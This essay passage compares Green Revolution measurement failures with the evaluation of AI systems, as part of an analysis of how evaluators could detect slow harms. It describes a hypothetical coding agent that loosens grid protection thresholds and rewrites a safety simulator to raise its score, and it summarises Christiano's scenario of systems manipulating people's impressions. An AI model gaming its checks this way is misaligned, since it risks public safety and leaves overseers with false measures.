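Indonesia lacked independent measurement, and outside testing meets part of that need for AI. But a test shows mainly what a model does during the test, so it can easily miss an effect that builds up over years. Evaluators inside an AI company are well placed to notice a model that cheats on its tests, but a gradual loss of skill among doctors, or a program that becomes harder to maintain, would show up mainly in hospitals and other companies.

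To detect such effects, evaluators would need to follow the same users or programs for years and compare them with similar ones that rely less on AI. They would also need companies to keep old models and records, the equivalent of the early soil samples missing at Los Baños. Limits on what evaluators may study could matter much more than a few months' delay in publishing their results, since the harm takes a decade to develop.

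### Where the comparison with farming fails

The push for higher yields worked through millions of farmers, who each responded to prices, advice and habit. Few of them looked for flaws in the way ministries measured success. Training an AI system searches much more directly for whatever raises the score, so it is more likely to find such flaws and exploit them thoroughly. But the objective is also easier to correct if the developer wants to, because the developer can change it for every copy of a model at once, while Punjab's government would have had to persuade or pay a huge number of farmers.

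Farmers also had purposes beyond the target. They ate the rice, drank the water and hoped to leave the land to their children. Many Indonesian farmers cut back on spraying once they had seen what it did. A system trained only on a score has no such reason to stop. Current language models are a less extreme case because they learned from human writing and can describe what happened to the planthopper if asked. That ability doesn't show whether the knowledge affects what they do when ignoring it would earn a higher score.

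AI also changes things faster than farming did. A field gives one or two harvests a year, while a company can deploy a new AI system to millions of people in a day. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an AI that changes the world ten times as fast needs revisions about ten times as often. But people don't lose skills or friendships any faster because the software is new, and a trend in noisy data can take many years to detect. Fast deployment helps when the damage is quick to see and repair, such as a software bug.

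The most important difference from farming is that an AI system may influence the measurements used to judge it. People also manipulated measurements in farming, as when Indonesian officials reduced the planthopper figures, but the planthoppers being measured did not. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and failed safety simulations. The agent can reduce power cuts by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it can pass the simulations by rewriting the simulator. Both changes improve its score while increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

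*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this could happen gradually across a society. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals that are harder to measure, such as fewer actual crimes. At first, life improves along with the measures. Later, systems increasingly improve the measures by manipulating people's impressions, and people find it harder to tell that anything is wrong. The essay is a forecast rather than evidence, and it assumes that people would keep relying on measures that had stopped working.

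If he is right, evaluators would need some measurements that the system can't influence, such as inspections of the physical grid or interviews with people who don't use the system. Just taking more measurements wouldn't be enough, because the system could influence the new ones as well. Inspections and interviews cost more and take longer than reading a company's own logs.
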